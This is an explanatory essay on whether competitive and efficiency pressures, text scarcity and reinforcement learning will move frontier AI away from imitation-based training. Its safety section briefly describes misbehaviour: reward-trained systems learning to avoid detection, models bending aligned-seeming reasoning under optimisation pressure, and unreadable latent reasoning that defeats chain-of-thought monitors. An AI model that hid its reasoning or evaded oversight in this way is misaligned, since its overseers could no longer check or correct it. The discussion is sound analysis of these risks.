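# Competitive and efficiency pressures pushing frontier AI away from imitation-based training

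## Imitation-based training and the argument that competition will end it

Imitation-based training teaches an AI system to reproduce data that people have made. Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude begin by learning to predict human-written text, one small piece at a time. Developers then add other kinds of training, and a growing share of it rewards a model for reaching a correct result by whatever method works. Many safety researchers credit the imitative part with making present models fairly easy to understand and steer. Some of them also expect that part to shrink or disappear, because other methods promise more capability for the money and developers don't want to fall behind rivals that use them.

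### How developers train a frontier model

Pretraining comes first and uses the broadest data. A developer gathers a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and splits it into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a single quantity, the next-token prediction loss:

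L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss for a text of T tokens is the average of the negative logarithm of p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token the author actually wrote. A token given a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, a token given one half has a loss of about 0.69, and a token given one in a hundred has a loss of about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the real text more probable.

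This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives the example of a base model given the question "What's the largest island in Indonesia?" The model may well continue with more trivia questions, because web pages that contain such a question often contain others.

Fine-tuning on examples turns the base model into an assistant. People write or select good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those answers with the same loss as in pretraining. The model is still learning to imitate text, but the set of texts is smaller and more carefully chosen.

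Reinforcement learning changes the procedure. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and that network supplies the scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a piece of code, the known answer to a mathematics problem, or a proof checker. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that training maximises

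J = average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here KL is a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities p have moved from those of the starting model p₀, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps p close to p₀. Human text no longer appears in the formula and can influence training only through p₀ and any human judgements behind the reward.

Current models also reason in writing before they answer. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, sends data through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it has to write something down. This written reasoning, called its chain of thought, then serves as working memory for the next steps. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, yet the chain of thought stays mostly readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025)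 attribute this to the language habits that models pick up in pretraining.

How much of a model's ability comes from imitation depends on how one measures it. Byrnes illustrates this with made-up numbers for a difficult proof. A network with random parameters might produce the right answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and verifiable rewards to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, nearly all of the improvement comes from pretraining. A customer would give more weight to the later gains, since a tool that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is close to useless and one that succeeds nearly a third of the time may be worth paying for. Byrnes uses the first measure and calls today's models mainly imitators, but grants that this could change if developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough.

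### Four ways to leave imitation

Moving away from imitation-based training can mean several changes, and a developer can make any one of them with or without most of the others.

One change is that the model learns from text or actions it generated itself, with human work only as a starting point. The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton recount in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language, began with roughly a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more.

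The standard for which outputs training reinforces, called the training signal, can also change. In pretraining, the standard is resemblance to what a person wrote. With human feedback it is a rater's approval, and with verifiable rewards it is a measured result. Silver and Sutton want developers to move fully to measured results. They argue that human raters judge an action before its consequences are known, so a model that learns from raters cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. They prefer signals from the environment, such as a student's exam results for a tutoring system or the tensile strength of a new material for a scientific one.

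A model might carry its intermediate reasoning steps in its internal numerical states instead of writing them out, which researchers call latent reasoning or "neuralese". Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for computation, and they expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones.

Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to have no text pretraining at all, which would be the most complete departure from imitation-based training. He calls such systems "brain-like", meaning that they acquire all their competence through reinforcement learning and planning, with no stage in which observed human text turns directly into behaviour.

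Four systems show how far these changes can come apart.

| System | Source of data | Training signal | Medium of reasoning | Text pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text predictor | Human-written text | Match with the next human-written token | A fixed number of internal steps per token | The whole of its training |
| Current reasoning model | Human-written text, then its own attempts | Match with human text, then human preferences and automatic checks | Mostly a written chain of thought | Yes, as the first and broadest stage |
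| Looped transformer | Whatever the developer chooses, usually as for a reasoning model | Whatever the developer chooses, usually as for a reasoning model | More internal steps per token, often with a written chain of thought as well | Usually yes |
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Win, draw or loss | Internal evaluations and a search through possible moves | None |

The looped transformer differs from an ordinary transformer only in its architecture. It passes data through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which lets it do more computation between tokens. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report that OpenAI built its Astra model this way. A developer could train such a model on the same text and with the same loss as an ordinary transformer, in which case it would have moved away from imitation only in its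 medium of reasoning.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is the furthest from imitation on every count. It benefited from exact rules and an unambiguous score, which few tasks outside games provide. Current reasoning models are harder to classify. They still start from human text and reason mostly in words, but much of their later training uses their own attempts and rewards that no person assigned. Their training data and signal have therefore already begun to move away from imitation. It is unclear how far this shift will go, and whether it will extend to the medium of reasoning and the text pretraining.

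### Why imitation might be safer, and why it might not

The case for imitation-based training is that a model that learns to predict human text well also learns human concepts, which people recognise and can use in instructions. When such a model reasons in writing, overseers can read the result and look for signs of bad intent. It picks up its goals, if it has any, along with the human behaviour it reproduces. Byrnes contrasts this with a system that gets its goals from a reward function. That system learns to want whatever scores well, and a reward meant to discourage bad behaviour may teach it only to avoid detection. Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the strongest claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would use such control to let everyone die. An AI that gained control and let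 everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, while imitative training pushes a model to be indistinguishable from one.

Some researchers doubt that predicting people makes a system resemble them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author could pick the primes first and multiply them, but a predictor reading from left to right has to factor the product, which is much harder. Because prediction can demand abilities the writer lacks, it need not produce a mind like the writer's. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries instead about what happens if imitation succeeds. People plan, so a good imitator of their decisions should end up containing a planner, with whatever dangers planners bring. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very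 thorough human planning looks nothing like seizing the world to make sure of an outcome, and that an advanced predictor would notice the difference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), however, names imitation learning alongside reinforcement learning as a method that may yield misaligned agents. Another doubt concerns the models developers sell, which combine imitation with other training. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that good behaviour rooted in pretraining stands up poorly to further optimisation, because a model under enough pressure to achieve hard objectives can learn to bend its aligned-seeming thoughts to fit the goal. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, find that the penalty tying a model to its predictive starting point can fail to restrain an advanced agent. Imitation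 could still be safe by itself, but both points suggest that its benefits may not survive being combined with other training.

The dispute over whether imitation is safer is unresolved, but the argument about competition does not require settling it, because it concerns what developers would do if imitation were safer.

### The argument in four premises

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) judged imitation learning "unlikely to be competitive" with other ways of training agents in the longer term, though perhaps good enough to produce research assistants that could help with alignment. It observed that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that the source has to be an expert, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that imitation will eventually stop being the main source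 of frontier AI's abilities. If language models keep drawing their abilities mainly from imitation, some other kind of system will overtake them. Imitation will also no longer be their main source of ability if someone finds a way to take them far beyond human data.

With competition added, the full argument runs as follows:

1. Imitation-based training is safer than the alternatives.
2. Other methods give large gains in capability or cost.
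3. A developer that forgoes those gains falls behind the developers that take them.
4. No enforceable agreement can remove that penalty.

Therefore developers will leave imitation-based training, even though it is safer.

The claim about safety explains why the forecast would be bad news, but the forecast does not depend on it. If the claim is false, developers can pursue the gains without this safety concern. One way to refute it would be to show that, among equally capable systems, those trained with more imitation deceive and disobey just as often as the others. Another would be to develop oversight that does not depend on imitation. Pachocki sees promise in training monitors that read a network's internal states directly. If such monitors became reliable, a model that reasons in numbers might be no harder to supervise than one that reasons in English.

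The claim about gains can be tested by measurement. Silver and Sutton assert that most high-quality human data has run out or soon will, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. Evidence against the claim would be experience-trained systems that improve only where an automatic check exists, or imitation that keeps improving at a similar cost. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) outlines how prediction, which is closely related to imitation, might keep up. The paper accepts that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it copies. But a predictor can be given a description of circumstances in which more capable people would exist, and then predict what those people would write. Its limit would then be the ability of any human who could conceivably exist, rather than that of the humans in the data, which may or may not be high enough. The gains could also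 depend on the kind of departure from imitation. For example, a new training signal might bring large gains and a new medium of reasoning trivial ones.

Pachocki's account of OpenAI's research offers evidence both for and against the third premise, that a developer who keeps to the slower method will fall behind. He writes that OpenAI directs its research toward AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, even though he does not think a great acceleration is the right collective choice. But he also expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold up general progress more and more. If he is right, a company that cannot read its models' reasoning may have to keep them off the market, which would make readable reasoning a commercial advantage. The premise would fail if a developer kept to the slower method for several model generations without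 losing its customers, staff or investors. It would gain support if one company's departure from that method led others to follow. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, reports that several researchers fear OpenAI may have set off a race toward increasingly recurrent models.

A working agreement would refute the fourth premise. Without one, a critic could still challenge the premise by describing a restriction that all parties would interpret the same way, a means of detecting breaches, and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. Pachocki calls for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime. The premise is also stronger than necessary for the argument, because developers would still abandon imitation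 if an agreement were possible but came several years too late.

Byrnes points to an enormous market for AI that can invent new sciences and industries, and expects someone to serve it sooner or later. On this version of the argument, even a developer without competitors would have a reason to move beyond imitation-based training, because the gains are large. An agreement between developers could relieve each of the fear that the others will defect, but each would still have to give up gains it wants regardless of what the others do.

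## How much human-written text is left

One reason to expect large gains from other methods is that imitation may run short of human-written text. Larger models need more text, people write new text slowly, and Silver and Sutton claim that high-quality human data is nearly used up. Their claim supports the argument about competition only if the text is running out and a shortage would push developers away from imitation. The evidence is much better for the first condition than for the second.

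### The stock of text

The stock of text is the number of tokens of human-written text that a developer could collect and train on. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, published the best-known estimate in 2024. It put the stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock excludes text too poor to be useful and counts good text several times, because models keep learning from a text when they train on it again.

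*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The paper then adjusts this total for quality and repetition. Experiments with filtered web data suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without hurting the model, and training on the remaining text repeatedly multiplies its value by three to five. Keeping a fifth of the text and counting it four times turns 510 trillion tokens into about 400 trillion, the figure in the paper. Epoch AI's summary rounds the stock to 300 trillion, a small difference compared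 with the width of the interval.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when a single training run would use the whole stock. The largest datasets of 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. They combined that trend with a projection of computing power and got a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, the same group wrongly expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, half of them from books, papers and similar collections. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text in training does little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The stock grew because developers learned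 to use more of the existing text, not because people had written much more, and it could grow again in the same way.

### What a training run on the whole stock would take

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for a model with N parameters and D tokens the total computation is

C = 6ND

For a fixed amount of computation, the best model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 0.3 D². With 300 trillion tokens, the best model has 15 trillion parameters and takes about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations to train. The paper's figure is higher, about 5 × 10²⁸, because it is based on 400 trillion tokens and computation rises with the square of D.

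The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI's current list of key findings. Using up the stock would take 54 times as much computation, which is about two and a half years of growth at the recent rate of about fivefold a year. If all of Grok 4's computation had gone into pretraining at the 20-to-1 ratio, the run would have used about 41 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of the stock.

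Developers rarely keep to that ratio. A smaller model costs less every time a customer uses it, so they often train a smaller model on more text, which researchers call overtraining. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The same text then lasts for a much smaller amount of computation:

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Operations that use 300 trillion tokens | Relative to Grok 4 |
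|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 54 times |
| 5-fold | 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 11 times |
| 10-fold, as for Llama 3-70B | 200 | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5 times |
| 100-fold | 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | about half |

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of human-written text by 2027 if they overtrained models 5-fold, and by 2025 if they overtrained them 100-fold. A profit-maximising developer might overtrain by up to 100-fold, according to the same analysis.

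### Demand in 2026

A dataset of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 that grew 2.4-fold a year would have reached nearly 60 trillion by 2026. The datasets developers describe publicly are much smaller. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi that publishes its complete training data, reports 22 trillion, about 10 trillion of them generated by other models. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a 20-trillion-token corpus for American company Arcee AI's Trinity models, only about half of it web text. The human-written part of each of the last two datasets is therefore smaller than the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

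None of these developers is at the frontier, and the leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets. Their demand for data seems to have paused and then picked up again. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern, which OpenAI chose not to do. For 2026, the most detailed public guess comes from the forum writer Vladimir Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*. Nesov infers from the capacity of data centres that the year's largest models took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and needed 160 trillion tokens. The token count is so high because Nesov assumes a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters and the best ratio of tokens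 to active parameters is several times higher than in a dense model. Nesov also assumes that 200 trillion distinct tokens exist, perhaps half of them text. On those numbers, a shortage begins in 2027, when the largest model would need 1.75 times the available data, and by 2031 it would need 15 times.

That would fall inside Epoch AI's window, but Nesov's calculation rests on a chain of assumptions, including the figure of 200 trillion. Epoch AI's key findings include no newer estimate of the stock, and the reports in its *Our latest work* for November 2026 deal with chips, spending and benchmarks. The 2024 forecast is still the best available, and nothing published since has confirmed or refuted it.

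The supply also increasingly includes text written or edited by AI. In a random sample of 10,000 web pages from July 2026, one in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited it (Chavda, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center, 2026). Developers who want only human writing now have to filter out the AI text or use older collections.

### Why a shortage slows progress instead of stopping it

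A standard formula for how a model's loss depends on its size and its data shows what happens at the limit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives it as

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. If D stops growing, a developer can still shrink the second term by adding parameters, but the loss can never fall below E + B·D^(−β). Progress continues for a while and then flattens. Epoch AI estimated that adding parameters to a model with 300 trillion tokens could bring gains worth up to a hundredfold increase in computation before the plateau.

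Developers can also use more computation on a fixed amount of text by training on it repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit by fitting a scaling law to models trained this way. Up to four passes over the data were nearly as good as fresh text for their models, and the benefit of further passes fell quickly. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition, so these gains can't be added to it. The results may also overstate the benefit for current designs. In the 2026 lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel puts the limit at about four passes for ordinary models but only about two for mixtures of experts. Nesov's projected models would exceed the two-pass limit in 2028.

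Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a model can be trained on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. They think this is the likely future, because web text grows about 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tried the usual remedies of repeating the text and enlarging the model. With too many passes, a model of 300 million parameters began to memorise its training text and got worse on text it had not seen. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

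Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters toward zero to discourage memorising. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as models grew, toward a projected limit of 3.43. Their second was to train several models independently and average their predictions. They estimate that averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would bring the loss to 3.27, lower than a single model of any size could reach. The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match the two remedies combined. They also compressed eight models into one of ordinary size that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so customers would not have to pay for running all eight.

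The gain was even larger when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, where 4 billion tokens used this way beat an ordinary pass over 73 billion.

These results may not hold at larger scales, since 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the stock. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from somewhat larger datasets and predict that the improvement will persist, but nobody has published such an experiment at frontier scale. If the fivefold gain holds there, the formula C = 0.3 D² implies that the same text would suit a training run about 27 times larger. If training runs grow fivefold a year, that would postpone the shortage by two years.

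### Private, licensed and non-text data

Much of what people write never reaches a search index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that all text might total three quadrillion. Because demand grows so fast, even this much text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Developers are also unlikely to get most of it. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, the quality is probably low, and rival companies each own part of the text.

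Small private collections can be more useful for training than their size suggests. DatologyAI, which sells data preparation, says it rephrased legal documents owned by Thomson Reuters into training text and raised scores on legal benchmarks by 5 percentage points, for less than 1% of the original pretraining budget. Printed books are another source. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), a Chinese report from TMTPost on AI companies buying up used books, describes single orders of 1,000 to a million copies and booksellers whose sales rose fivefold within months.

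Paying people to write is possible only on a small scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Images and video wouldn't prevent a shortage for long either. The same researchers estimate that the web's images amount to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. Scientific measurements are far more plentiful, with genome data alone forecast to reach millions of terabytes a year, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from them, and a model that learned to predict genomes would not be imitating people anyway.

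### Text written by models

Developers have mostly responded to scarcity by having models write more text, most simply by rephrasing existing text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a test in which a small model rewrote German web text that a quality filter had rated as poor. The model turned 84 billion tokens into 73 billion tokens in the style of textbooks, children's books or blogs. A language model trained only on the rewritten text performed about as well as models trained on text that was good to begin with. The filters in Epoch AI's estimate discard 60% to 90% of the web, so an inexpensive way to make the rejected text usable could enlarge the stock several times over.

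Human-written text is already scarce in some languages. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers generated 4.5 trillion tokens, largely because there is too little Korean text.

The best-known objection to training on synthetic data is model collapse. A model trained on human text produces rare words, facts and styles a little less often than people do. A second model trained only on the first one's output gets fewer examples of them and produces them even less often, and after several rounds the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023. Epoch AI wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

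But collapse depends on how the text is made. The strongest version of the experiment replaces human data with model output in each round, and later studies found that mixing the two, or varying the generated text enough, reduces the damage. *K2-Horizon* describes generating varied text at scale by combining independently chosen prompt attributes, with 66 billion distinct combinations for programming tasks alone, and by basing much of the writing on documents retrieved from the web. Repetitive text compresses better, so the developers compressed the generated text to check its variety and found that it compressed about as much as natural text.

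*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and removes web text from training altogether. Its developers, led by the French company PleIAs, began with 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model wrote questions about each passage, and another answered them using the passage and a related one, producing almost 80 billion tokens. The developers then trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same design and amount of computation but different data. The model trained on synthetic text scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than the two trained on Wikipedia or on educational documents, even after those two were given extra training in answering questions. But it did much worse than a comparable commercial model on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. The comparison also understates how much human text the synthetic model depended on, because the models that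 wrote the questions and answers had learned from web-scale data and from a frontier model's output.

Data with no human origin has done badly as a substitute for human-written text. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that a model could first learn general structure from artificial sequences, such as nested brackets or the evolution of patterns on a grid. With only 100 million tokens of natural text and a fixed amount of computation, models made better predictions when all the computation went to repeated passes over the natural text than when part of it went to any of the artificial sequences. The researchers also traced one earlier success, a 5.4% improvement, to a poor choice of starting values for the network. The advantage disappeared with better values. Mixing the artificial sequences in throughout training kept the model from forgetting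 what it had learned from them, but did not significantly improve its predictions of natural text. The paper concludes that a separate first stage is a poor way to use synthetic data, but does not rule out that such data can help.

So far, scarcity has not led developers to give up pretraining. The K2-Horizon team still spends most of its computation on predicting text. It also found that ordinary web text becomes more valuable as models grow. It predicted that the data mixture that worked best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of three at 32 billion. The predicted differences were only about two points, but they suggest that large models do not outgrow human writing.

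### Whether synthetic text is still imitation

A model trained on synthetic text still predicts the next token with the same loss, but another model chose that token. Whether this counts as imitating people depends on how the text was produced. A rephrased web page keeps most of the human content because only the wording changes, not the facts and arguments. When a model writes a solution to a mathematics problem from scratch, a second model trained on that solution imitates people only indirectly. If the first model had gone through reinforcement learning, the second also picks up the habits it acquired there.

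Filtering adds a further shift, which can be calculated. Suppose a model writes each text x with probability p(x), and an automatic checker accepts a share a of everything it writes. The accepted texts then have probability p(x)/a, and a new model that reproduces them perfectly has moved away from the old one by

KL = log(1/a)

in the same measure that the penalty in reinforcement learning uses. A checker that accepts half of all texts moves the model by 0.69, and one that accepts one in a thousand moves it by 6.9. Repeated rounds can carry it further each time. Such a procedure looks like pretraining, but it rewards correct results much as reinforcement learning does, and it can favour methods that no person would have used. AlphaProof's training, mostly on proofs it had generated itself, lies well along this path.

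Current pretraining text has mostly not gone that far. The K2-Horizon team deliberately left most of its synthetic text unchecked. It reasons that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding all such solutions would reduce variety. Without a checker, the text stays close to what the model that generated it would normally write.

Even unfiltered synthetic text can depart from human language. The reasoning in the PleIAs dataset is written in a compact shorthand of arrows, symbols for certainty and doubt, and special tokens, so that a small model can fit more steps into limited space. Removing it lowered the score on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%. The models learned this notation through ordinary next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning, and a developer who wanted a denser or less readable notation could teach it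 the same way.

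## Whether learning from experience is more efficient

A shortage of human text would matter less if AI systems could generate useful training data themselves. Silver and Sutton believe AI systems can do this by acting and learning from the results, because the data from an agent's own attempts improves as the agent does. They do not expect synthetic text to fill the gap, because an improving model soon outgrows any fixed procedure for producing it.

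### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton expect future systems to differ from today's language models in four ways. An agent would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise over many months and adapt its advice to the trend. The agent would also act on the world directly, by running code, operating a telescope or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Its rewards would be based on the measured consequences of its actions. Finally, it would plan with a "world model", a learned predictor of what its actions will cause, and would not have to reason in human terms.

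"Welcome to the Era of Experience" defends non-human reasoning with a historical comparison. An AI that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by testing ideas against the world, which a pure imitator cannot do. But the people who ran those tests had also learned a great deal from their predecessors, so the comparison is a better argument for adding experience to imitation than for replacing imitation.

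Reinforcement learning is decades old, and Silver and Sutton explain why it lost ground to language models. It produced systems that mastered board games and video games, but it did not carry over to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Training on human text gave models broader abilities, and most of the field switched to it. Silver and Sutton think agents that can operate computers now make it possible to combine that breadth with learning by trial and error. For vague goals, they suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. If a user wants to get fitter, for example, the agent's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time.

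Silver and Sutton concede that agents that learn from experience would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that systems further from human data and human thinking may be harder to interpret. They also note that the time needed to gain experience in the physical world naturally slows these agents' progress, since a drug trial, for example, cannot finish overnight. The same delay limits how efficiently agents can collect data from physical experience.

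Investors have put a large sum into learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind and now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports for Fortune that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the investors. The law firm Goodwin (2026), which advised some of the other investors, describes the planned product as a system that "discovers all knowledge directly through its own experience", starting with elementary motor skills. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence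 bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres. This funding shows that a developer can finance a departure from imitation before it has a product, but it is not evidence that the method works better.

### Three meanings of "more efficient"

A training method can be more efficient because it needs fewer examples, needs less computation, or keeps improving after another method has levelled off. Silver and Sutton mainly make the third claim about learning from experience. AlphaZero is the standard example, since it found new strategies in chess and Go that human players later adopted, but it does not show that learning from experience takes few examples or little computation.

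Learning from experience clearly needs fewer human-made examples than imitation does, since AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started from. If the system's own attempts also count as examples, the number needed depends on whether training starts from scratch or from a pretrained model. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), agents that learned simple Atari games from scratch needed millions of hours of play, while a pretrained language model can improve markedly within ten steps of reinforcement learning.

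Each of those steps is large, however. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each step used 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem, or 8,192 attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each. Ten steps would take more than 80,000 attempts.

### How much information a reward carries

The best-known argument that reinforcement learning wastes computation counts bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

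H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of one half. At a success rate of 1% the average is only 0.08 bits. A success would then carry 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred attempts, and each of the expected failures carries less than 0.015.

In pretraining, every token of text provides a signal, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates its size in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). At the start of training, a token provides at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a typical vocabulary. The model soon learns to predict most of the text, so for most of pretraining a token provides about 3 bits. Ord assumes that one attempt by an early reasoning model is roughly 10,000 tokens long. Such an attempt provides at most one bit, compared with about 30,000 bits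 from the same length of pretraining text.

| Success rate | Bits per pass-or-fail attempt | Attempts needed to match 10,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 370,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 2.6 million |

Longer tasks widen the gap, because a software task that takes a million tokens still ends in a single pass or fail, while a million tokens of text carry about 3 million bits. Generating attempts also uses chips less efficiently, because a model has to write its tokens one after another, whereas in pretraining it processes a whole passage at once. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining.

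Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit from one source may be worth far more than a bit from another. Much of the information in web text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, whereas a reward indicates whether the task succeeded. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the 200 steps came to about 1.6 million attempts, so pass-or-fail rewards would have supplied at most 1.6 million bits, about as much information as 550,000 tokens of text. That much extra web text, the length of a few novels, would hardly change a model of that size, yet the rewards improved both models' mathematics scores. To earn those rewards, however, the models may have had to write as many as 27 billion tokens.

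*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers more evidence that the value of the bits matters more than their number. Training a model to predict its own successful attempts gives a signal at every token, yet it reportedly works less well than reinforcement learning on the same attempts. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only new information is which attempts passed, and the method discards the failures.

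Training on failures is itself an advantage. Reinforcement learning makes a model's unsuccessful attempts less probable, so it corrects the errors that model makes. Human text is mostly finished work, which rarely shows such errors or how to recover from them. Cheng and colleagues also trained their two models to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger model. One of them, Google's Gemma, then got worse in every area outside mathematics. The other, Alibaba's Qwen, came from the same family as the model it imitated and kept more of its abilities, but it also got worse in many areas. They explain this by saying that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's own methods work, while imitation pulls it toward the methods of the model it imitates.

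Developers can also make rewards denser, for example by giving credit for partial success. Ord notes that a reward expressed as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Silver and Sutton's proposal would go much further, because an agent with a world model learns from everything it observes after each action. Its signal could be as dense as that of pretraining. The bit count is therefore an objection to pass-or-fail rewards, the method developers now use on language models, but not to learning from experience in general. An agent that learned this way would again learn mostly by prediction, but it would predict the world instead of human text.

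The count of bits does explain why reinforcement learning on language models starts from a pretrained one. A few relevant bits can improve a model that already succeeds occasionally, but they cannot teach it English. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict examples that resemble the tasks it will later practise. If this raises its success rate from 0.1% to 10%, each attempt provides about 40 times as much information. Imitation currently makes learning from experience practical, and a developer that dropped it would lose that benefit.

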